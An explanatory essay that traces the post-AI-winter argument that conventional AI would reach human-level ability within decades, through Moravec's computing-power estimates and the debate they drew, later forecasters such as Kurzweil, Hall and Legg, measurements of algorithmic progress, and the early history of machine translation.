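# Will conventional AI research reach human-level ability within a few decades? The argument made after the AI winter, and how it has fared

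## What is the argument, and who made it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science aimed at making machines do what people do by thinking, such as understanding speech, proving theorems or navigating traffic. Its most ambitious goal is human-level AI, a machine able to do nearly all the work, or nearly all the mental tasks, that people can do. In the 1950s many experts expected capable robots within a decade or two. Those robots did not arrive, and after two collapses in funding many researchers became wary of predicting dates.

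From the mid-1990s to the mid-2010s, a number of researchers and forecasters argued that ordinary AI engineering would probably reach human-level ability within a few decades, and they gave dates. Computers had begun to translate text, take dictation and steer vehicles on public roads, all tasks that earlier programs had failed at, and they expected companies to pay for better versions.

### The two AI winters

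An AI winter is a period when funding for AI research and interest in it both fall. Researchers were already using the term at a conference in 1984, by analogy with nuclear winter. Historians usually date the two main winters to 1974–1980 and 1987–1993, though some extend the second to 2000.

Machine translation was among the early promises. In 1954 IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a program that translated Russian into English, and newspapers wrote about a robot brain. The program handled 49 selected sentences with a vocabulary of 250 words. American agencies then spent about $20 million on translation before a critical 1966 report from the government's ALPAC committee ended the funding.

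In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, to review AI research. He saw some success in automating particular industrial and military tasks, and some in modelling brains and behaviour, but he judged the attempt to join the two by building general-purpose robots a failure. The main problem he identified was "combinatorial explosion". The possibilities that a program has to search multiply with every element added to a problem, so a method that solves a toy puzzle becomes too slow on a real one. Programmers could get round this only by typing in large amounts of knowledge about one narrow subject. Lighthill expected researchers to give up on the robot-building work within 25 years. The council published the Lighthill report in 1973, and the government then ended support for AI at most British universities.

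Through the 1960s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, gave the leading laboratories money with few conditions. In 1969 Congress told it to fund work with a military mission, and by 1974 AI projects had trouble finding support. The cuts included a speech-recognition contract worth $3 million a year. Hans Moravec, a roboticist who lived through them, later blamed his colleagues for a "web of increasing exaggeration", in which each proposal had to promise at least as much as the last.

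Funding returned in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from interviews with specialists. One of them, XCON, reportedly saved the Digital Equipment Corporation $40 million over six years, and by 1985 companies were spending more than a billion dollars a year on AI. Japan set aside $850 million for "Fifth Generation" computers that would converse, translate, interpret pictures and reason. But expert systems could not learn, were expensive to maintain and made absurd mistakes on unusual inputs. The market for the specialised computers that ran many of them collapsed in 1987, DARPA cut its AI spending again, and the Japanese project ended in 1992 with its main goals unmet.

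The word "winter" fits the big laboratories better than the field as a whole. The historian Thomas Haigh notes that membership of the main American special-interest group for AI grew from 1,241 in 1973 to about 3,500 in 1978. So the number of researchers was growing during the worst of the first winter, which makes it hard to blame the poor results on a lack of people.

Still, the field's reputation suffered. Some computer scientists avoided the phrase "artificial intelligence" for fear of looking like dreamers, and called their work informatics or machine learning instead. The stigma lasted well beyond the early 1990s. Shortly before co-founding the AI company DeepMind, Shane Legg (2009) wrote in a blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, that most of the researchers he knew who were aiming at general intelligence kept that aim out of their papers because they did not want colleagues to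 think they were cranks. Anyone who forecast human-level AI therefore had to explain why the field would succeed this time.

### Three routes to the same goal

People who thought human-level AI was possible disagreed about how to reach it. In conventional AI, which the economist Robin Hanson calls "the usual methods", people design and train software to perform tasks, using hand-written rules or learning from data. Brain emulation avoids this design work. Armstrong and Sotala, in a classification of predictions about AI, describe it as scanning a human brain and simulating the scan on a computer. Simulated evolution would let programs vary and compete, and keep the best of each generation, in the hope that intelligence emerges as it did in nature.

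The boundaries between approaches are not sharp. In the lecture slides *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008), Nils Nilsson, one of the field's early leaders, listed six things that AI researchers had tried. He put neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units that adjust to examples, under "trying to imitate the brain". They belong with conventional AI, because engineers design and train them for set tasks like any other software and don't have to scan a brain to make one. Nilsson told his students that they would have to wait and see which approach would succeed.

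The forecast covers only conventional AI because its evidence comes from conventional engineering. Yearly improvements in speech recognition, for example, are some evidence of where that engineering is heading, but not of when microscopes will be able to record a whole brain or how much computing it would take to repeat the work of natural selection. Moravec (1998) made this restriction explicit in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* He wrote that his estimate of the necessary computing power was probably too low to simulate actual neurons, and was meant for efficient programs that do the same job as whole assemblies of neurons.

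### What counts as human level

A predicted date for human-level AI means little without a definition of the term. The most useful definition from this period is the "employment test", which Nilsson proposed in 2005 to replace the Turing test. A machine passes the Turing test if a judge who exchanges typed messages with it cannot tell it from a person. To pass the employment test, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and progress is measured by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably.

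Nilsson took his examples from an American list of job classifications. The Foresight Institute, a Californian organisation that promotes emerging technologies, reproduced a sample, which includes computer programmer, paralegal and proofreader, but also dishwasher, roofer's helper, home health aide, and marriage and family counsellor. He expected colleagues to protest that nobody would ever automate all of those jobs, and he answered, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?"

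Other definitions are easier to meet. Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, suggested a robot that can walk into an unfamiliar home and make coffee. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested one that can enrol at a university and earn a degree. MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, called the employment test more demanding than either. The employment test cannot be passed before the coffee test, because a machine that can do a housekeeper's job can also make the coffee.

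The predicted date also depends heavily on whether manual work counts. Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape that computers flood from the bottom up, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. If he was right about the order, a definition limited to desk work gives an earlier date than Nilsson's list of jobs, many of which need abilities near the peaks.

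The employment test is ambiguous, because a thousand separate programs, each built for one occupation, could in principle pass it. Nilsson argued instead for general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any of these jobs. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes him at length on this point. By 2008 he was telling students that little work on such systems was going on, even though AI methods had found uses in medicine, geology and business.

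### The argument, premise by premise

No single author wrote the argument out in the form below, but its parts recur from one forecaster to the next.

1. AI research stalled for reasons that have now passed.
2. Tasks that people once thought required understanding, such as translating a text or following speech, are yielding to machines.
3. These successes will make money, and the money will pay for more research.
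4. Nobody knows of a barrier between present methods and human level.
5. So conventional AI will probably reach human level within a few decades.

The argument depends heavily on its explanation of the stall. Without that explanation, forty years of work and repeated promises with no machine near human level are evidence against the conclusion. If some removable obstacle held everyone back, those forty years are weak evidence about the next forty. But the explanation was in dispute. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought existing computers were already fast enough. McCarthy thought the field lacked theory, and joked that it needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. If he was right, the cause of the stall had not passed, and cheaper computers would not remove it.

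The claim that no barrier is known is the weakest evidence of the four, because the optimists of the 1950s could have said the same. They learned only by trying how much a program would need to know about a sentence's topic to pick the right sense of a word.

Even if all four premises are true, they support "eventually" much better than "within a few decades", because they show only that the field is advancing and that nothing visible will stop it. Predicting a date also requires some measure of how much progress is still needed. Each forecaster supplied one, and their versions of the argument differ most in that measure.

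### Moravec: 1991 to 2008

Moravec, of Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, gave the fullest version of the argument. He was already optimistic in the middle of the second AI winter. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he expected a thousandfold rise in computing power over ten years to make possible robots with the senses and movements of a reptile. In his 1998 paper, he acknowledged that many long-time AI researchers scoffed at talk of decades and thought a few centuries more believable. He replied that the field should not be judged as if it had made steady progress for fifty years. He said it had "marked time for thirty of them" because the computers researchers could afford had stayed at about one million instructions per second from 1960 to 1990.

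He added that this power had doubled every year since 1990, and that "seeds long ago alleged barren are suddenly sprouting". Machines read print, recognised speech and translated. Robots drove across the country. In 1996 a theorem prover called EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years.

He used hardware trends to estimate how long the remaining progress would take. He estimated the brain's computing power from that of the retina, then extended the price trend of computers until a cheap machine would match it. This led him to predict that home computers would match the brain's computing power before 2030. He gave a separate, later date for machines able to deal with any subject as intelligently as a person, which he expected "within another half century", or around 2048.

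By his own account in 2004, he pushed his forecast back twice. In the mid-1970s he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could supply the necessary computing power in about ten years. By the end of the 1970s he expected to need about twenty, with the kind of effort that went into the weapons laboratories. In the mid-1980s, with no such effort in sight, he moved the date to 2020 or 2030, and he roughly kept that estimate afterwards. The early dates were not simply wrong, since they depended on spending that never happened, but they do show that his forecast was sensitive to guesses about funding.

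Moravec's later article *Rise of the Robots* (*Scientific American*, 2008) updates a piece he first published in 1999. It adds DARPA's races for driverless vehicles, in which several finished a 132-mile desert course in 2005 and several drove for half a day in urban traffic in 2007. It gives 2040 as the date for a freely moving machine with human intellectual abilities. It also contains the plainest statement of the premise about money, that commercial success "will provoke competition and accelerate investment in manufacturing, engineering and research". Sales of robot vacuum cleaners would fund cleaning robots with arms, and sales of those would fund general household robots.

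He proposed a test for whether AI faces a barrier other than computing power. If it does, we will someday find skills that robots cannot master even when their computers match the whole brain, and he wrote that "there is no evidence yet for such a missing principle". The test is fair, but nobody could have run it in 2008, because by his own figures a typical personal computer was still at least 10,000 times too weak. We would therefore expect a lack of evidence at that point whether or not a principle was missing.

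The article also contains a short-range forecast that person-sized robots would be able to dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish by 2010. The forecast appears in both versions, nine years apart, and proved too optimistic.

### Kurzweil and Hall

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor whose companies had sold text-reading and speech-recognition systems, gave the best-known date. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he predicted human-level machine intelligence by 2029, by which he meant a machine that passes the Turing test. He denied that AI had failed, pointed to the narrow systems already at work in industry, and extrapolated the falling price of computing, as Moravec had done. For the software, he expected brain scanning to improve until engineers could work out the brain's methods and reuse them. This is different from copying one person's brain, but a good part of his case still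 depends on progress in neuroscience, outside conventional AI, and successes in translation or dictation are not evidence for that part.

J. Storrs Hall made a more modest claim in a post for the Foresight Institute, *AI: how close are we?* The post is undated, but it treats 2020 as the end of "the coming decade", so it dates from about 2010. Hall thought researchers already had the techniques to build the equivalent of "a dull but functional human", running on a rack of servers. It could learn by imitation and from teaching, and would have a limit on what it could learn, "but then so do quite a few people". To judge the remaining distance, he invited readers to go through the skills in the table of contents of the standard AI textbook and see how many of them programmers could already handle.

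Hall thought the obstacle was cost. Putting all these techniques into one system would take a huge coordinated project, AI was "a cottage industry", and the result, equivalent to one more dull human, would not be worth the price. Cheaper hardware might change that calculation by 2020. He therefore relied heavily on the premises about tasks yielding to research and the absence of barriers, but he changed the premise about money, arguing that the economics must improve before AI can take off. He said little about the earlier stall. He was cautious about robots and doubted that any existing machine could come close to passing the coffee test, which also suggests that Moravec's forecast for 2010 was wrong.

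The argument's weak point is integration. A textbook describes methods that each work on their own problems, and nobody had shown that they would work together. Adams and colleagues, a group that included Hall, quote a warning that a design that meets some of the requirements for general intelligence may not extend to the others while still meeting the first ones. If so, this last step is a research problem, and more funding for known techniques might not solve it.

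### Legg and the late versions

Since about 1999, Legg had been predicting "roughly human level" artificial general intelligence (AGI) for 2025. His 2009 post gave a probability distribution that peaked at 2025, with a mean of 2028 and a 90 per cent range from 2018 to 2036. At the end of 2011 he left the forecast unchanged. *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence with application to AI safety problem* (Shakirov, 2016) quotes him as giving a log-normal distribution (one with a longer tail towards later dates) with a mean of 2028, provided that "nothing crazy happens like a nuclear war". He also expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learnt.

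Legg's reasoning has less in common with Moravec's than the dates suggest. Like Moravec, he thought computing power was probably no longer the obstacle, but his 2009 post doesn't use translation, dictation or driverless cars as evidence. He thought the open question was whether anyone could find the right algorithms, and he looked to brain research for clues. Neuroscientists had evidence that the brain learns from rewards by a method that machine-learning researchers had also developed, and Legg took this as a sign that the method belonged in a working design. He expected neuroscience to help much less with the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which he called the really tough nut to crack. He guessed that machine learning would produce a substitute for it within ten years. So his forecast is about conventional AI, and he used neuroscience only for hints about what to build.

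Carl Shulman, a researcher who commented under the post, objected to Legg putting 90 per cent probability on an 18-year window. He argued that Legg needed a good explanation of why people with similar knowledge disagreed, and named Josh Tenenbaum of MIT, an expert in both AI and the study of the mind, as someone who disagreed strongly. Legg answered that the few people he knew who followed all the relevant fields had roughly similar estimates, but conceded that this was quite likely a selection effect.

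The objection looks right, and Legg's own numbers support it. In a 2011 interview he gave a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50 per cent by 2028 and 90 per cent by 2050, assuming no global catastrophe. He was now putting 80 per cent on a span of 32 years, whereas the blog post had put 90 per cent on a span of 18. His central date was unchanged, but he had become much less certain of it. In the same interview he called "human level" a rather vague term, since any machine would be better than people at some things and worse at others.

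By 2016 deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, had given the argument new evidence. Shakirov reviewed recent results in translation, image recognition and speech, and concluded that human-level AI was reasonably likely within five to ten years. He stated the money premise more concretely than anyone before him, predicting that billions more dollars would flow into language research once machines translated almost as well as professionals. He also claimed that networks already performed at about human level on the functions that take up some 70 per cent of the cortex. He saw no reason why the other 30 per cent, which by his own account includes complex reasoning and complex language, should be much harder.

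## Was a lack of computing power the reason for the stall?

Moravec gave the most specific explanation of why AI made so little progress between 1960 and 1990. He thought researchers had been working on computers about as powerful as an insect's nervous system, and that clever programming could not make up for the lack of power. He also put numbers on the claim, so it can be checked.

### Thirty years at one MIPS

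Between 1960 and 1990, computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful by Moravec's measure, millions of instructions per second (MIPS). AI researchers saw almost none of that growth, because their budget for each machine shrank about as fast as computing got cheaper. *Power and Presence* (Moravec 1998) traces this decline from the $10 million supercomputers that defence money paid for in the mid-1960s. Each later generation of laboratory machine cost about a tenth as much as the one before and ran at about the same speed.

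| Period | Typical machine for AI research | Approximate price | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | PDP-10 | $1,000,000 | just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid- to late 1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | about 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

Funding fell after the Vietnam War, and a growing number of researchers shared what was left. By 1990 a 1-MIPS machine was so cheap that nobody needed a cheaper one, so as prices kept falling, researchers bought faster computers. The power available to a single AI program then doubled roughly every year, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998.

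To show that this mattered, Moravec listed what vision programs could do at each level of computing power. With 1 MIPS a program could follow a white line, with 10 it could track a patch of grey in a complicated scene, and with 100 it could follow a road. Programs that read printed text relied on hand-built detectors for the parts of each letter at about 10 MIPS, and began to learn unusual typefaces from examples past 100 MIPS. The extra power let programmers replace hand-written rules with learning, as well as run the old programs faster.

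He also pointed to the few fields that still had access to the largest machines, especially computer chess, where programs kept improving throughout the freeze.

### From the retina to the brain

To work out how much more power AI needed, Moravec started with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understood it well, and roboticists had written programs that did a similar job. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each carrying a signal about edges or movement in one patch of the image, and the retina processes about ten images a second. A vision program needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. The sum is therefore:

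1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images a second = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.

Moravec took the brain's volume, about 1,500 cubic centimetres, to be 100,000 times that of the retina. Scaling up his estimate for the retina gives 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second, for the whole brain. He expected machines costing about $1,000 to reach that level in the 2020s. Getting there from the 500 MIPS of 1998 takes just under 18 doublings. If power had kept doubling every year, machines would have reached 100 million MIPS in about 2016, so his forecast allowed for some slowdown.

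Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain had risen before. He recalled that in 1974 he compared switching operations in the brain with those in electronic circuits and got 10^12 operations a second. In the mid-1980s he scaled up from the retina by neuron count and got 10^13. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, reasoning that neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and got 10^14.

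Several readers published objections to the 1998 paper, and Moravec answered them. Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, questioned its account of the stall. Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, argued that the retina may be a poor sample of the brain because it is highly optimised and has much the same structure throughout. It is also a flat sheet, whereas the cortex appears to be a dense three-dimensional network that could do significantly more computing.

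He made his own estimate without using the retina. He divided the cortex into about 10^8 columns of cells and assumed that each connects to 1 per cent of the others, which gives 10^14 links. If each link carries 100 signals a second and each signal takes one instruction, matching the cortex requires 10^16 instructions a second, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

Sandberg also objected to scaling by volume. By his count, the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. This smaller ratio lowers the requirement to between 10^12 and 10^13 instructions a second, which would make Moravec's estimate too large. Sandberg mistakenly concluded that it might be one or two orders of magnitude too small.

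Moravec defended volume as the better guide, because evolution can build one large neuron as easily as two small ones and should favour whichever does more computing in the same space. He conceded that the retina was untypical and said he would have used another structure if he had known of a program that did the same job as that structure. He didn't know whether using the retina made his estimate too high or too low. The retina might be unusually efficient, since vision is so important, or unusually inefficient, since it has to be thin and transparent.

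The effect of this uncertainty on the forecast date depends on how fast computing power grows. If it doubles every year, an error of a factor of 100 moves the date by less than seven years. If it doubles every two and a half years, the same error moves the date by nearly 17. Moravec's forecast could therefore be roughly right even if his estimate of the brain's computing power was far off, as long as hardware kept improving as fast as it did in the 1990s.

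Later work produced a similar estimate. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimation. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations a second would be enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain. That is ten times Moravec's figure, but the two estimates are not fully independent, because one way of applying Carlsmith's methods scales up from Moravec's work on the retina.

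### Whose computer sets the pace?

Hanson asked whether the theory was about the typical researcher's computer or the most powerful one that any AI researcher could use. If progress depends on the typical computer, the field could speed itself up by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. If it depends on the most powerful one, a list of typical workstations is the wrong evidence. Hanson thought that some AI researchers had used Connection Machines, computers with thousands of small processors, before 1990.

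Moravec answered that in 1992 he had spent a sabbatical trying to fit his robot program onto a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors. The processors communicated so slowly that he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, while his desktop computer already gave him 20. The fastest machine AI researchers could usefully run was therefore not much better than the typical one. He agreed that if 99 per cent of AI sites had had their computers confiscated and given to the other 1 per cent, those sites would have had a hundred times the power, or about a seven-year lead. But he thought the political reaction would have cut funding by 90 per cent. Hanson replied that each remaining site would still be well ahead, and asked whether Moravec endorsed the plan.

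Moravec then built a small model. In it, a researcher costs $100,000 a year, and so does a workstation with full support. The workstation starts at 100 MIPS, and its power doubles every year at the same price. Human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, a millionfold increase, or about 20 doublings. A thousand researchers with a workstation each would cost $200 million a year and succeed in year 20.

Now fire all but ten of them and share out the computing budget. Each survivor gets a $10 million supercomputer, 100 times as powerful as a workstation. That is worth between six and seven doublings, so the hardware is ready in year 14. (Moravec left the saved salaries unspent. Putting them into computers as well would bring the date forward by about another year.)

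The ten researchers also have to make every discovery that the thousand would have made. A thousand people working for 20 years put in 20,000 years of work, and ten people working for 14 years put in 140, so each of the ten would have to be more than 140 times as productive. Moravec didn't think they could do this, because research is largely trial and error, and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". Hanson replied that the model was incomplete without an account of how the number of successful trials depends on both people and machines. He added that if a larger workforce had no drawbacks, the best plan would be to stop all research and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

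This exchange weakened Moravec's claim considerably. He still called computing power the "pacing factor" under the conditions of the time, but he now accepted that AI also needs many attempts by many people. His model predicts when the hardware will be ready, on the assumption that the discoveries will be ready by then.

Events since then favour the view that the largest computers matter most. In 1998 Moravec thought nobody would devote a $20 million machine to making one artificial human when millions of inexpensive real humans were available. AI companies have since spent far more than that on the machines that train their best systems. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, estimated that a single site could repeat the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading language model of 2023, more than 20 times in a month.

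### Was knowledge the real shortage?

Hanson also objected that Moravec's examples of progress that followed hardware were unrepresentative. They came from chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition, fields that many AI researchers had long avoided because they thought processing power was the limit there. These researchers had chosen problems that they thought were limited by knowledge, and they blamed slow progress on how much of it somebody would have to encode. If they were right, faster computers would do little for those problems, and success in speech recognition would be little guide to progress on them.

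Moravec replied that the founders of AI had made "a giant mistake" in trying to get full intelligence by reproducing only the conscious surface of thought. He argued that most intuition is unconscious and needs both enormous processing power and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether the link between hardware and progress would hold for acquiring that knowledge. Moravec didn't answer directly, but said that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases, that bigger systems would need much more data gathering, and that he hoped a commercial robot industry would pay for it.

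Another commentator, the Polish computer scientist Włodzisław Duch, thought that speed and the proper program structure were both necessary. He cited Japan's Fifth Generation project, which had advertised how many logical inferences its machines would make per second, but "not much came out of it". Moravec replied that scale still mattered much more than most AI researchers believed. He asked whether a mouse, whose brain is only about a thousand times smaller than a person's, could achieve human intelligence, and pointed out that computers fell short of the human brain by a far larger factor.

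Both sides turned out to be partly right. Language models, which are networks trained to predict text, learn facts and usage from that text, so nobody has to enter the knowledge by hand. Training them takes a great deal of computing, as Moravec would have expected, but also a great deal of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists data, computing and algorithms as the three inputs that drive progress. Much of the text comes from the internet, so a laboratory with a vastly faster computer in 1975 would still have had nothing comparable to train on. Moravec's account of the stall leaves out this lack of training text.

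### Did the hardware arrive?

Moravec's forecast of computing speed has held up well. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, performs about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. That is ten times his estimate for the brain, and newer chips are faster still. His price forecast is also roughly on course. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives the H100's release price as $34,000. At that price, $1,000 bought about 3 × 10^13 operations a second in 2022, roughly a third of his estimate for the brain. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has doubled about every two and a half years since the early 2010s. At that rate, $1,000 would buy enough computing power to match his estimate by about 2027, without adjusting for inflation. That is within the period he forecast, although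 the price covers only the chip and not the rest of the computer.

The comparison is rough because Moravec had in mind the instructions of a general-purpose computer that could run any program at full speed, while AI chips reach their highest speeds only on massively parallel arithmetic. Part of the chips' progress also came from using less precise numbers, since halving the precision roughly doubles the speed. The systems architect Dan Clemmensen had foreseen something like this in the 1998 commentary. He suggested that cheap reprogrammable chips could reproduce Deep Blue's specialised power for other tasks, and that human-level AI might then be "'merely' a small matter of programming". Specialised hardware has kept its advantage for AI, though Moravec thought the advantage might be fleeting.

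The memory forecast has fared worse. Moravec assumed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion connections, or 100 million megabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so matching that figure would take more than a thousand of them.

Even on a chip as fast as the brain, a modern AI system has to be trained. A brain doing 10^14 operations a second would do about 10^23 in thirty years (about a billion seconds), which is a crude measure of the computing behind an adult's abilities. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, about 200 times as many. For Grok-3, which xAI released in 2025, the estimate is 4.6 × 10^26, more than 4,000 times as many. Carlsmith's figure for the brain would divide these ratios by ten. Sandberg's would divide them by a hundred, which still puts GPT-4's training at about twice the brain's thirty-year total.

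Moravec had expected something of the kind, but he greatly underestimated how much computing the training would take. He wrote that robots would learn on big computers at the factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the ones they carried, and that the manufacturer would then copy the results into every robot. If the robot's own computer matched his estimate of the brain's computing power, the factory computer would need nearly seven years to train GPT-4.

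By this measure, developers passed human-level computing power some years ago, but ability has not kept up. Epoch AI's *Publications* page lists a test from November 2026 in which none of six leading models met the standard the organisation sets for its own employees on real work tasks. Moravec allowed for a delay, expecting the hardware in the 2020s and full human ability only around 2048. But during that delay, something other than processing power must be lacking.

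Computing power has also grown for a different reason than he expected. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the amount used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. Cheaper chips explain only a small part of that, because Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar improves by about a third each year. Most of the rest comes from developers buying more chips and running them for longer.

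### How much came from better algorithms?

In his comments, Sandberg asked, "How much do algorithms matter?" Moravec didn't address the question, but the answer affects how much of the stall we can blame on hardware.

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) was an early attempt to measure the contribution of better algorithms. According to MIRI's announcement of the study, it covered logic-problem solvers, chess and Go programs, physics simulations, factoring large numbers, a kind of industrial optimisation, and some forms of machine learning. Gains from better algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 per cent as large as gains from hardware. Most improvements were small and followed one another fairly smoothly. The study covers a period before the recent rise of deep learning, and several of its fields have little to do with AI, but it suggests that progress never depended on hardware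 alone.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, made a similar estimate for language models. They first placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using results from 38 tests. They then assumed a simple relationship:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Training compute is the number of operations used in training. The number k measures how much a model gains from more training compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms, so a higher b means better results from the same compute. Models in one generation of Meta's Llama family share a training recipe, so k was estimated by comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives about 6, so each year developers needed about one-sixth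 as much compute as the year before to reach the same level.

By the same figures, the leading models improved by about 0.55 units a year, and better algorithms alone would have produced about 0.3 of that, or roughly 55 per cent. In *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, Eli Lifland also attributes about 55 per cent of progress to software. Neither figure is precise. Ho and colleagues' estimates of the yearly reduction in required computing ranged from none to fiftyfold, depending largely on which Llama generation they used to estimate k.

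Other estimates are scattered just as widely, partly because they measure different things:

- Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, holds data and model size fixed and gets about 1.6 times a year.
- *The Price of Progress* (2025) works from the falling cost of running open models, removes the effect of cheaper hardware, and gets about 3.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at how quickly developers cut the computing needed to reach a level of capability that somebody has already reached.

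In February 2026, Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* was that the rate is about ten times a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. This time he included improvements made after a model's main training. He was suspicious of the number because it implies that the language model DeepSeek-V3 should be a million times more efficient than GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, although their designs are not very different. Ho thinks better training data explains much of the gap. For the rest, he points to a few algorithms whose advantage grows with the amount of computing.

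*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) provides the main evidence for that last idea. Its experiments compare the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, with the older LSTM design. The Transformer was about 6 times as efficient with 10^15 operations of training, and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 operations gives a total efficiency gain of more than 20,000 times, nearly all of it from the switch to Transformers and from a better balance between model size and data. Ho calls the extension heroic, because it goes five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. If it is even roughly right, much of what looks like algorithmic progress needed bigger computers before anyone could benefit from it, and the split between hardware and software is partly artificial.

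Better methods, however, can reduce the computing a model needs. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5, the better model, with less computing by putting more effort into the later stages of training. The saving applies only to the final training run. Including experiments, the total computing for GPT-5 was probably higher, so even this improvement in method may have depended on a large supply of computing.

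### What the computing account explains

These figures let us test Moravec's explanation for the stall, which nobody could have done in 1998. The Transformer was about six times as efficient as its predecessor at a training run of 10^15 operations, which is tiny by current standards. At 1 MIPS, that run takes about 32 years, so a researcher who had thought of the design in 1980 could not have found out that it was any good. At the 500 MIPS of 1998, it takes a little over three weeks. Moravec was right that slow computers could make a good idea look worthless, and the failures of the 1970s and 1980s are weak evidence of how the same ideas would have done on better machines.

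Human-level AI may still have been possible on the old machines. McCarthy thought they would be sufficient with the right theory. The success of methods that need far more computing power doesn't prove him wrong, because it shows only that researchers found another approach, which the old machines couldn't run.

The calculation also supports Hanson. By Moravec's account, a supercomputer in 1990 did a billion calculations a second and could have finished that 32-year run in under two weeks. But such machines were used to design nuclear weapons and break codes. Moravec admitted that AI laboratories lacked them partly because McCarthy and others had taught generations of students that more power was unnecessary. So a shortage of money and a mistaken belief about how much computing power the field needed both held AI back, until cheap hardware made them matter less.

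The years before 1990 are therefore only weak evidence that human-level AI is very difficult. Hardware trends are still not enough to predict when it will be reached, because they don't show how many discoveries will still be missing when a machine is fast enough.

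## What did progress in machine translation show?

Forecasters judged how many discoveries were still missing by looking at the tasks machines had begun to do. Translation seemed especially informative because, according to a well-known argument from 1960, a machine can't translate well unless it knows a great deal about the world. If that was right, a machine that translated well would already have a large part of general intelligence.

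### "The box was in the pen"

The argument came from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli philosopher and logician. MIT hired him in 1951 as the first full-time researcher in machine translation, and by 1960 he had become one of the field's sharpest critics. An appendix to his survey *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* contains a very short story about a child called John, who looks for his toy box and finds it. The story includes the sentence "The box was in the pen."

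"Pen" can mean a writing instrument or an enclosure where a small child plays. Many languages have different words for the two, so a translator must choose. When a text says that a toy box is in the pen, readers choose the enclosure without noticing, because they know that a toy box fits in a playpen but is too big for a writing pen.

Bar-Hillel expected colleagues to reply that a better program would look at more of the surrounding text. He answered that it could read the whole paragraph, or even a whole book, and still not find out which kind of pen was meant, because authors don't bother to state the sizes of boxes and pens. The machine would need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary. He dismissed this as "utterly chimerical", because the number of facts people know is in effect infinite. He concluded that fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible, and recommended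 that machines and human editors share the work.

He claimed that translation needs knowledge of the world and that nobody can give machines this knowledge. Anyone who treats good machine translation as a sign of general intelligence has to accept the first claim and reject the second.

### The ALPAC report

In 1964 the American agencies that paid for translation research set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), under John Pierce of Bell Labs. Its report, *Language and Machines* (1966), was mostly about whether the research was worth the government's money. The committee found no shortage of human translators. Readers found unedited machine output harder to understand than a human translation, and correcting the output cost at least as much as translating from scratch. The committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect" of useful machine translation.

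It recommended more research on language and better tools for translators, but the funding ended, and American work on machine translation nearly stopped for a decade. Some projects elsewhere survived by choosing easier texts. From 1977 a Canadian program called METEO translated public weather forecasts from English into French. Forecasts use a small vocabulary in fixed patterns, so problems like the one with "pen" rarely arise.

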